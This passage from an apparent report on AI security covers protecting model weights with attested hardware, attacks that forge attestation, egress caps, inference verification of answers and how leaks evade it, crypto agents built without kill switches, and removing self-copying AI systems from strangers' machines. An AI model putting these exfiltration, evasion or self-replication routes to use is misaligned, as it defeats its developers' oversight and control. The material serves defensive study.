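Suppose an employee of the cloud company changes the program so that it saves the decrypted weights to disk. This changes the program's measurements, so the key server does not send the decryption key. Someone who copies the encrypted weights from storage gets 140 gigabytes of data they cannot yet read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep the files until the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

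### What attestation leaves to people

Like a signature, attestation does not show that a program is safe, because an approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass every check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to read the source code, build the program independently and compare the result with the version in use. A developer that finds a flaw also has to withdraw approval from the old version, or an attacker could start that version and receive the key.

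The key server may be an easier target than the chip. If it is part of the cloud company's key service, someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the rules to give themselves access. A developer can run its own key server instead, but must then build and defend it. A third option is to generate the key inside the trusted execution environment and never let it leave. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls for this at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand capable state hackers. This option is hard to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage for the key.

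These measures protect weights only after the developer has encrypted them. A forgotten unencrypted copy from training would be much easier to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest either destroying such copies or running the final stages of training inside protected hardware too.

### Protecting the GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. Nvidia's H100 was an early GPU with built-in support for confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside trusted execution environments. In one design, the main processor only passes on data it cannot read, and the GPU decrypts the weights. In another, a protected program on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU.

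A developer can also attach a GPU without such features to a protected virtual machine. The weights then travel to the GPU unencrypted, which leaves them open to some attacks. The largest models run on many GPUs at once, so their weights and results also need protection on the links between the GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links outside their design.

The method is fast enough to be practical. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown below 7% for typical language-model requests on an H100.

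### Who uses it

Companies have mainly advertised this hardware as a way to protect customers' data. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that without it, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. In September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere added the hardware to Model Vault, a service that runs models for businesses, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' prompts. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models so that auditors can check that it does not log or export data.

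Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing a similar service. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027. It also argues that the same machines could protect weights, because a thief would have to break the protections that secure users' prompts.

Weights most need protection when a model runs in the customer's own building. Google offers its Gemini models this way, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that the chips' confidential computing is meant to protect both the models and the customer's prompts from unauthorised access. A customer that tried to take the model would be the malicious host.

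Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of a business that wants to keep sensitive records on its own machines, while the model's developer wants only approved software to use the weights. A company called OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for such cases, the Weight Custody Manifest, which is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights and lists the conditions for releasing their key. One changed measurement can change the decision to release the key. The standard is at an early stage. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

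Protected hardware also does not guarantee a trustworthy service. Miller describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. The hardware may not have failed, since a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected program. Customers therefore need to know where the protection begins.

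### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Some attacks need only control of the host's software, while others need physical access to the machine.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Outcome | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's finding on AMD chips, February 2025 | Control of the host's software | Could load unauthorised code into the processor itself | AMD issued an update |
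| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Physical access and a device that costs about $50 | Broke the protection on Intel and AMD servers | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Physical access and equipment for under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Control of the host's software | Could read and alter protected virtual machines on AMD chips | AMD issued an update |
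| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and equipment for under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Could take over protected virtual machines on AMD chips | AMD issued an update |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious of these for AI developers. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, they could produce valid-looking attestation evidence for unprotected software. They also ran GPU workloads outside protected hardware while passing Nvidia's attestation checks. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

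A forged attestation would defeat the third step of the key-release procedure. The key server would accept the forgery as proof of approved software and send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key server, but would not need to break into the developer's servers.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue fixes for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Both companies say their products were never meant to stop attackers with physical access. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. The researchers recommend that key servers accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, or verify where the hardware is.

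The makers' position is defensible for a guarded data centre, where few people can touch the servers. It is much harder to defend when the developer fears the machine's owner, because a customer who hosts a model in its own building has all the physical access an attack requires. For now, developers would be unwise to rely on this hardware alone to protect valuable weights on a customer's premises.

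### Who gains from the malicious host problem

A developer faces the malicious host problem when its unencrypted weights end up on a thief's machine, because the thief can replace any harness that checks for a licence or blocks certain requests. Secure hardware can prevent this only if the thief never gets both the encrypted weights and the key.

When an AI system has copied itself to someone else's computer, the owner of that computer can read the copy's instructions and notes, save its disk for investigators, see which machines it contacts, and delete it. The owner can also pause the copy, which then cannot respond. The owner would learn little from the weights, since nobody can read a model's intentions from billions of numbers, but may learn a lot from the instructions and notes.

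This advantage is useless to an owner who does not know the copy is there. Few people would check a television box for a language model, and even a company may overlook one on a busy server.

Other owners know about an intrusion but have lost control, because an intruder with administrator rights can lock them out of the machine's software. The owner can still switch the machine off or erase it, and a cloud company can stop a rented virtual machine from outside. Recovery then depends on someone having physical access to the machine or control of the hypervisor, and on the machine not being too important to switch off.

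A self-copying program is hardest to contain when the owner protects the copy, as someone who releases a worm or expects to profit from an AI agent will. Outsiders then have to persuade a cloud provider to act or get a court order. If the owner rents a trusted execution environment, the cloud provider can't inspect the program's memory, but it still knows who pays the bill and can shut the machine down.

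### AI agents that their makers cannot control

Some developers use this hardware to give up control deliberately. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) analysed ten public talks and interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying AI agents that hold the secret keys to their own cryptocurrency wallets inside trusted execution environments. One developer said that an agent's makers had no access to its email or Twitter account.

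The people interviewed mainly wanted to remove the need to trust a human operator. An investor who gives money to an ordinary AI agent has to trust that its developer will not take the money or secretly change the agent. If the agent alone holds the key and attestation proves which program is running, the developer cannot do either. Wilhelm and colleagues used similar reasoning for their shopping program, but there the hardware protected the customer from a host rather than the program from its own developer.

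A language model can make mistakes or be misled, even on protected hardware. In an experiment called Spore.fun, where AI agents issue digital tokens and produce new agents, strangers filled one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated it as its own. The protected hardware kept the program intact, but the agent collected the false information itself. In an ordinary system, the developer could correct the agent's memory or stop the agent. Hu and colleagues found that agents of this kind have no kill switch by default, and that adding one restores the human control the design was meant to remove.

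Spore.fun added a switch that makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. This removes agents that investors have abandoned, but an agent that makes money by harming people would keep running.

Most of these agents can still be stopped today, although Hu and colleagues describe them as designed to be unstoppable. The owner of a machine with a trusted execution environment can still switch it off. Many agents also send their requests to a model on a company's servers, and one developer in the study said that most would collapse without outside data or access to such services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that an agent with a wallet can pay its bills but still depends on people who can shut down its servers.

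Stopping every copy of an agent is harder, because a network of volunteers' machines has no single owner and a copy that stops on one may start on another. One cloud developer told Hu and colleagues that it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down permanently. But the hardware attacks give machine owners some power over these agents. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of applications that rely on Phala's software, and Spore.fun used Phala's cloud. A weakness that exposes a developer's model weights could also expose the wallet of an AI agent that nobody else can control.

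*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the more advanced system that some people expect. It would work without supervision, earn enough to cover its costs, copy itself to new machines and adapt when conditions change. Such an agent need not be "rogue", because it might earn its money by selling useful services. The essay *On the Loose* also draws this distinction.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw unreliable work over long periods as a central obstacle. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, where the best agents had completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The test does not measure whether an agent earns more than it spends, and Fable's weights remain with Anthropic, but lack of skill is now a much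 weaker reason to expect such agents to fail.

### Who would be responsible

If an agent of this kind causes harm, the possible defendants include the developer who launched it, the people whose machines ran it and the investors who hold its tokens. Hu and Rong (2026) call this diffused accountability in *Sovereign Agents*. Hu and colleagues argue that existing law may struggle because the agent runs in many countries at once, the hardware resists outside control, and punishing the person who launched the agent may not stop it. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

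Despite these difficulties, there are still people the law could hold responsible. A court could treat deliberately launching a program that nobody can stop as negligent. One developer in the study accepted legal responsibility because their company kept the agent running. The creator of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, considered setting up a charitable trust whose board would hold the chatbot's assets and guide it.

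Hu and colleagues also discuss technical rules, including a "Know Your Agent" scheme modelled on banks' identity checks. Agents would register and build a reputation, and a network could restrict or remove those that behaved badly. Like the permits in Telescript, the scheme would work only on machines whose owners chose to enforce it.

### Chips that run only licensed work

A Weight Custody Manifest limits which machines can run a model. Some researchers have proposed the reverse, a chip that limits what its owner can run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes a security module that would stop an AI chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a valid operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (RAND, 2024) discusses licences that allow a fixed amount of computing.

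If a licence covered 720 hours of use, a chip running continuously would stop after 30 days unless the owner obtained another licence. Baumann proposed a similar energy allowance for mobile agents, but the host's software would enforce it instead of the chip. Thieves could not use stolen chips for long, and an AI system could not run indefinitely on a chip whose licence nobody renewed. But the chip could not detect whether a runaway copy or the owner's own work was using up the hours.

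In 2025 Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious design that would check the work itself. A separate processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, monitor the chip's use and enforce rules that could be updated later. Current chips already have some of the necessary features, such as attestation and checks on their own software. The complete system was still a proposal, and it would have to resist physical attacks much better than today's trusted execution environments do.

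Efforts to build such controls into products have focused on the simpler task of locating chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed location checks for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. The software would help find smuggled chips but would not restrict what they could run.

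Nvidia strongly opposes remote off switches. In an August 2025 blog post, it called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the US government. Central control is a serious concern because whoever controlled the licences, or stole the signing key, could disable a competitor's data centre or another country's hospitals. Requiring several governments to approve each change would make abuse harder but might delay urgent changes.

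Privacy is easier to protect, at least in principle. A chip that reported every job to a regulator would reveal trade secrets and personal data. A chip could instead check the rules locally and report only whether each job complied. Users would still have to trust that the chip sent nothing more, which is one reason for the 2025 proposal to make the design open source.

It is also unclear how a chip would recognise forbidden work. A list of approved models would have to change whenever a customer trained or compressed one. Without such a list, the chip would have to tell models apart by their computations, which are mostly multiplications that look alike from one model to the next. Nvidia tried a much simpler restriction in 2021, when it sold graphics cards that slowed down if they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limit on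 the first of these cards, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had removed it from most later ones.

A restriction on AI chips would have to withstand much more determined attackers and would apply only to new hardware. Millions of unrestricted GPUs are already in use. These proposals also do not cover the cheap consumer chips in the television boxes on which Zhou and Freeman ran a language model.

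## Limiting outgoing data to prevent the theft of weights

A mobile agent of a few kilobytes could leave a network in a fraction of a second over almost any connection. The weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more, while the text it sends to users is much smaller. A developer can therefore set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a set of machines in a given time. The cap can be high enough for customers to get their answers but low enough that the weights would take weeks or months to get out.

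Capping the rate of outgoing data follows Lampson's compromise of accepting a leak and limiting its rate. The cap works even if an intruder controls every server behind it, as long as the intruder does not control the equipment that enforces it. That equipment can be very simple, such as a cable with limited bandwidth.

### Days to remove the weights

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the case for such limits in 2024, and the 2026 blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* builds on it. Greenblatt pointed out that most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small files that an intruder can send out quickly, whereas model weights are very large. The shortest time a theft over the network could take is

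days to remove the weights = size of the weights / data allowed out per day.

| Data allowed out per day | 1 terabyte of weights | The same weights, compressed 16 times | 140 gigabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 15 hours | 1.4 days |
| 5 gigabytes | 200 days | 12.5 days | 28 days |

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown and Mazeika estimate in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that this could make the weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) develop the same concern in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Compression would probably help a thief less if the developer already stores its weights in compressed form.

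These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance, but customers would then get no answers and somebody would notice. A thief who took a tenth of the allowance would need ten times as long. However, a developer has to set the cap above average traffic to cope with busy hours, and a thief can use the spare capacity without slowing anyone's answers. If customers use 100 gigabytes a day and the cap is 150, a thief could use the other 50 to take a terabyte in 20 days.

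A limit on outgoing data gives the developer time to notice a theft and stop it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began containment nine days after its agents first broke in. In nine days, a thief could take 900 gigabytes of a 1-terabyte model under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, but only 45 gigabytes under a cap of 5 gigabytes a day.

### How much text has to leave

The cap on outgoing data cannot be lower than the traffic customers need, so the method depends on how much text a model produces relative to its size. Greenblatt expected this ratio to be low for a developer's best model, because if customers used a model so heavily that its output far exceeded the text it was trained on, the developer would do better to spend more on training. Only the answers have to leave the data centre, since prompts travel inwards and the model's private reasoning can stay inside.

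Greenblatt imagined a future model that writes a book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. That is 800 trillion tokens, or 1,600 terabytes at two bytes each. Greenblatt guessed that the model's weights would take up 100 terabytes, so without compression the books would be 16 times larger than the weights. If compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, a rate Greenblatt called optimistic, the books would take up only 10 terabytes. The argument therefore relies heavily on compression.

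Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could steal the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Greenblatt later found it somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models.

Current estimates of outgoing data are rough. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, based on the traffic of the marketplace OpenRouter. The post miscalculates that traffic as 500 gigabytes a day, when OpenRouter's trillion daily tokens come to 2 terabytes at two bytes each. It also assumes that half of those tokens are output, while a reader suggests 10% in a comment. Correcting the arithmetic and using 10% gives 0.8 terabytes a day for OpenAI, which is close to the original estimate.

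The same reader estimates that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. If outgoing data were capped at normal traffic, sending out the weights would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days. An egress limit alone is therefore too weak for a busy service.

A developer can also limit outgoing data from smaller groups of machines. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, sends out about 1.4 megabytes of text a second, or roughly 120 gigabytes a day. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 1.34 terabytes, so sending it at that rate would take about 11 days. Services that produce images need looser caps. In the paper's small test, image generation reached 700 kilobytes a second with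 only one request every two seconds.

### RAND's security levels and developers' statements

Limits on outgoing data are one part of protecting weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
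| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what the highest security level might require. The weights would sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and a physical bandwidth limit at the edge of each enclave would keep them in even if every other measure failed. To move more data between enclaves than the limit allowed, staff would have to carry it on encrypted drives. A model that serves the public could hardly run this way, because customers have to reach it over the internet.

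Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its ASL-3 safeguards included egress limits, but did not say how much data could leave per day. According to the reader's comment on the blog post, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses securing "multi-terabyte model weights", which would take correspondingly longer to remove than the single terabyte in the table.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted which outside services its high-risk work can contact. This differs from a cap on outgoing data, because a permitted connection can still carry a great deal of data. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels to set targets for models with certain dangerous abilities. Outsiders can't tell from these targets whether Google caps outgoing data.

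Lisa Thiergart says in the talk *Security* that developers do not publicly state which of RAND's security levels they have reached. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging these defences. If a company announces that it limits outgoing data, they cannot tell whether a theft would take one day or 200 days.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

An egress limit restricts the amount of outgoing data regardless of its content, so an intruder who controls the servers might disguise parts of the weights as answers to customers. In November 2025, Roy Rinberg, Keri Warr of Anthropic and three colleagues proposed checking the answers themselves, a method they call inference verification.

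The check depends on how a language model chooses its words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software picks one at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later "random" choices. Anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed should get almost exactly the same answer. The procedure has four steps:

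1. The developer logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks a random sample from the log.
3. It runs the same model with the same seed and works out which token an honest server should have chosen at each position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce.

Even honest servers produce small differences, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, an ordinary computer gets a very slightly larger result for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 than for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the software picks. Still, more than 98% of tokens matched in the team's tests. The trusted machine allows for mismatches by estimating how likely rounding is to explain each one.

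Checking answers takes much less GPU time than producing them. The trusted machine already has the whole answer, so it can examine every position in one pass, while the original server had to produce the tokens one by one. It also needs to check only a sample of the answers. If 1% have been tampered with, checking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. The team estimates that one GPU could check the output of about 200,000 others.

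On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the text channel usable for theft. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of legitimate tokens. A server that sends a terabyte of text a day could then leak at most 5 gigabytes a day without detection, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

The 0.5% is an upper limit, and the team expects real thieves to do considerably worse. But it holds only if the trusted machine and the log have not been tampered with, the intruder can't predict which answers the machine will check, and no data leaves by another route. Staff also have to act on the warnings, because the check does not block anything itself.

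### False alarms and slow leaks

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce seven or eight false alarms in 250 answers of 300 tokens each. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that goes off at the first token the earlier method classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, the alarm went off for 98% to 100% of honest test streams, depending on the model. It also missed every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed.

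They replaced this alarm with a running score that combines evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. The score starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a mismatch and falls after each answer without one. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain one, and the score is multiplied by 2.8 after those answers and by 0.8 after the others. On an honest server the average multiplier is

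0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise. If half the answers contain such a mismatch, the score typically grows by about 50% per answer and passes 200, the alarm level, after about 13 answers.

An average multiplier of 1 means that an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring goes on. Adding another 1 in 200 for errors in the initial measurement brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those in the initial measurement, so a developer has to measure again after changing either.

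The researchers tested the score on four models. Attackers who knew the seed leaked data at three different speeds.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Attacker with the seed: leaks detected within 250 answers, from slowest to fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

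The new alarm never went off for an honest server and detected every attacker who lacked the seed, so keeping the seed secret is itself a valuable protection. The evidence is limited, however, because the 1,000 test streams were built by drawing repeatedly from a limited set of answers.

Even with the failure on Qwen3-30B-A3B, stealing weights would be slow. The fastest leak on that model carried 0.03 bits per token, about 0.2% of what a token could carry, which is below the ceiling from 2025. At a terabyte of text a day, removing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take well over a year. A short secret could leak much sooner, since a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers.

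Developers also have a commercial reason to install such checks. *DiFR*, a companion paper, uses the same comparison to detect errors or tampering by companies that run open-weight models for customers. A system that regularly catches faulty answers is more likely to keep its funding than one used only to detect theft.

### Compressing the answers

A developer can also lower the cap by shrinking the legitimate traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to do this, all of which use a smaller, less sensitive model that runs both inside and outside the protected data centre.

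The simplest method compresses each token using the small model's predictions. The copy outside makes the same predictions, so a token to which the model assigns a high probability takes very little data to send. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, which is 0.03 bits at a probability of 98% and 10 bits at 1 in 1,024. Without compression, each token would take about 17 bits.

On real conversations with chatbots, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding small files that adapt the model to a subject, such as programming or fiction, brought it down to about 10%. The customer still receives exactly the original text.

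If the customer doesn't need the exact wording, the large model can first rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. For competition maths problems, this brought the text down to between 3% and 4%. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* works out what each method would mean for a terabyte of weights behind a cap that starts at a terabyte a day:

| Method | Minimum time to remove the weights |
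|---|---|
| No compression | 1 day |
| Small model's predictions | 5 days |
| Predictions adapted to the subject | 10 days |
| Brief rewriting, then compression | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 days |

In the last method, the small model outside the data centre drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The large model replies yes or no to each, and the small model revises its draft. The large model can work out the questions by running its own copy of the small one, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the data centre.

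On easier tests, letting a small model ask a larger one questions fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the larger one could solve. On harder tests, it fixed 7% to 38%. Much of the improvement came from giving the small model another chance to think. On a set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 23% of its mistakes with the large model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions. On competition maths, it did better without the large model.

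The large model could also see the correct solutions when it replied, which it could not do in real use. Reaching 250 days is therefore a distant prospect, and the blog post says the method isn't ready for use. The 10 days from adapted predictions are much more realistic, because no information is lost. But that method still requires both copies of the small model to make identical predictions, and the rounding differences that complicate inference verification can make a compressed answer unreadable.

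Compression and verification could work together, since compression reduces how much data can leave and verification reduces the share of it that a thief can use. But a developer should not multiply the two gains, because nobody has tested how much stolen data compressed answers can still carry.

### Where the limits fail

A cap has to cover the combined outgoing data from all the places that hold the weights. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each may send out 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder with access to all ten could remove a terabyte in one day instead of ten. The same applies to groups of GPUs within a data centre. Breaking into many sites without being noticed is harder than breaking into one, but sites that run the same software may share a security flaw.

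Growth in traffic also weakens the defence. The reader who commented on the blog post extrapolated that Google's output might have grown 16-fold in eight months. If the cap had to grow as much while the weights stayed the same size, a theft that would have taken ten days would take 15 hours. Larger models offset some of this because they have more data to steal. According to the same comment, Elon Musk said that Grok-4 has 3 trillion weights and Grok-5 has 6 trillion.

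Limiting outgoing data protects smaller models much less. A company may run an open-weight model with a private adapter, a small file that customises it for the company's work. According to the blog post, a 100-megabyte adapter could be stolen in 2.4 hours if the company allows a gigabyte of outgoing data a day. If the company compressed its normal traffic tenfold and lowered its limit to match, the theft would still take only a day.

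Insiders may be able to steal weights without using the customer-facing network. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says the RAND report identifies 38 kinds of attack, and many involve no large upload. An employee might have access to a backup or development machine that the cap doesn't cover, or might carry a drive out of the building. Developers can extend the cap to development machines, but they then need an exception for moving a model to a new data centre, and whoever approves exceptions becomes a target. Guards, searches and a rule that two people must be present protect against the theft of drives, which network limits can't prevent.

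Some valuable secrets are also too small for a cap on outgoing data to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that in a brief conversation, an employee can pass on some of the methods behind a model. With enough of that knowledge and enough chips, a competitor could train a similar model without stealing any weights.

A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate another model's answers. A billion tokens of answers take up 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a terabyte of daily traffic, and the competitor receives them as ordinary replies to a paying customer. Inference verification would not flag these replies, because the model wrote them. Identity checks and limits on each customer's use are better defenses against distillation, although a competitor can spread its requests over many accounts.

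A cap also does not stop an intruder or an AI system from running an unauthorised copy on the developer's own chips. To find such a copy, the developer needs usage records for each chip.

Egress limits do not help with open-weight models. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. An AI system built on an open-weight model can copy itself to a new machine without sending its weights, because the new machine can download them from a public site.

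## Finding and removing copies on other people's machines

If an AI system has already spread to strangers' computers, defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Computer scientists first faced this problem around 1980, with self-copying programs they wrote to do useful work.

### The worms at Xerox

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that used these idle machines. Each worm ran on several machines at once. To add another, it queried computers one at a time until a free one accepted the request and restarted with a copy of the worm. The researchers used worms to show a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, make wake-up calls by telephone, and test network connections between as many as 120 machines.

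Researchers left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted as it moved between machines. They could not tell which machines were still running it, and some were in locked rooms.

The researchers had built an emergency stop into every worm. They sent a message across the network that stopped all the worms, but 100 dead machines were left around the building. They also wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew too large. Later worms ran for weeks without trouble.

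The emergency stop worked because even the faulty copies responded to it, but nobody can expect a hostile program to do the same. Counting copies, as the watcher did, works without the program's cooperation but requires a view of the whole network. Xerox had that view, but nobody has one of the internet.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread between Unix computers through software flaws and weak passwords. New copies were supposed to stop if the machine already had one, but one in seven kept running, so copies piled up until machines became too slow to use. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

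Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue captured copies of the worm and disassembled them. Berkeley circulated the first fixes within about 12 hours, and most sites recovered within a few days. Many administrators had disconnected their machines from the network, which kept the worm out but cut them off from the emails that explained how to stop it. Restarting a machine cleared the worm from memory, but the machine was soon reinfected unless somebody had fixed the flaws the worm used.

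All copies of the Morris worm used the same few ways in, so closing those protected a machine from every copy. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues built generates a new attack for each target, so defenders would have many more flaws to repair.

### Growth against removal

Anthropic expects an AI system built on small models to double its number of infected devices every few days, as Nolan reports. Suppose the number doubles every three days. It then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day, so 1,000 copies become 1,260. Defenders have to remove 260 of them, or about 21%, to get back to 1,000. In general, if copies double every T days, the share that defenders must remove each day to hold the number level is

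1 − 2^(−1/T).

Small differences in the removal rate have large effects. The table starts with 10,000 copies that would double every three days if nobody removed any.

| Share removed each day | Daily change in the number of copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +13% | Doubles in 5.5 days |
| 20% | +0.8% | Doubles in about three months |
| 25% | −5.5% | Less than one copy left after 163 days |
| 30% | −12% | Less than one copy left after 74 days |
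| 50% | −37% | Less than one copy left after 20 days |

Defenders also have to keep going to the end, because a single surviving copy could grow back to 10,000 in 40 days.

The calculation assumes that all copies are equally easy to find and that the supply of vulnerable machines never runs out. In practice, defenders would find the easy copies first, so removal would slow down. Growth would also slow as the worm ran out of targets. Defenders can slow growth further by repairing machines before the worm arrives. If repairs stretched the doubling time from three days to six, defenders would need to remove only 11% of copies a day.

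### How long intruders go unnoticed

With a three-day doubling time, half of all copies have to be gone within three days of starting, or the number will rise. Companies usually take much longer than that to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intrusion that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

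If defenders took 14 days to remove half of the AI copies, the doubling time would rise from 3 days to only 3.8. One copy would become about 230 in a month instead of about 1,000.

Copying can be much faster. In the Palisade experiments, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues argue that human responders could not keep up with that pace. But each of those copies had a suitable, vulnerable machine already available. The worm in Guan and colleagues' simulated company took about five days to reach half the network, which is probably a better guide to the pace on mixed equipment.

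Mandiant's figures are also an imperfect guide because they mostly describe human intruders, many of whom work hard to avoid detection, while a language model is more conspicuous. On the other hand, the figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, and they come from organisations that could hire investigators. Only 52% of these organisations found the first evidence themselves, and the owner of an infected television box would be much less likely to notice.

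### What gives a copy away

Traditional worms could be tiny. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long, and the number of machines it infected at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, far too fast for people to respond. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests is about 119 gigabytes, so copying it would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for 16 minutes, which defenders could look for. Air and colleagues list other signs, including unusual GPU activity, newly started inference software and network scans.

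Defenders also know where a large model can run. A company with 10,000 computers, 50 of which have suitable GPUs, can search those 50 first.

The same signs are much weaker evidence in a data centre that does AI work, where staff move models and start inference software every day. A search for one fixed pattern would also have missed many of the copies in the Palisade tests, because the AI agents transferred the weights in several ways and used different folders and settings. Sometimes an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine.

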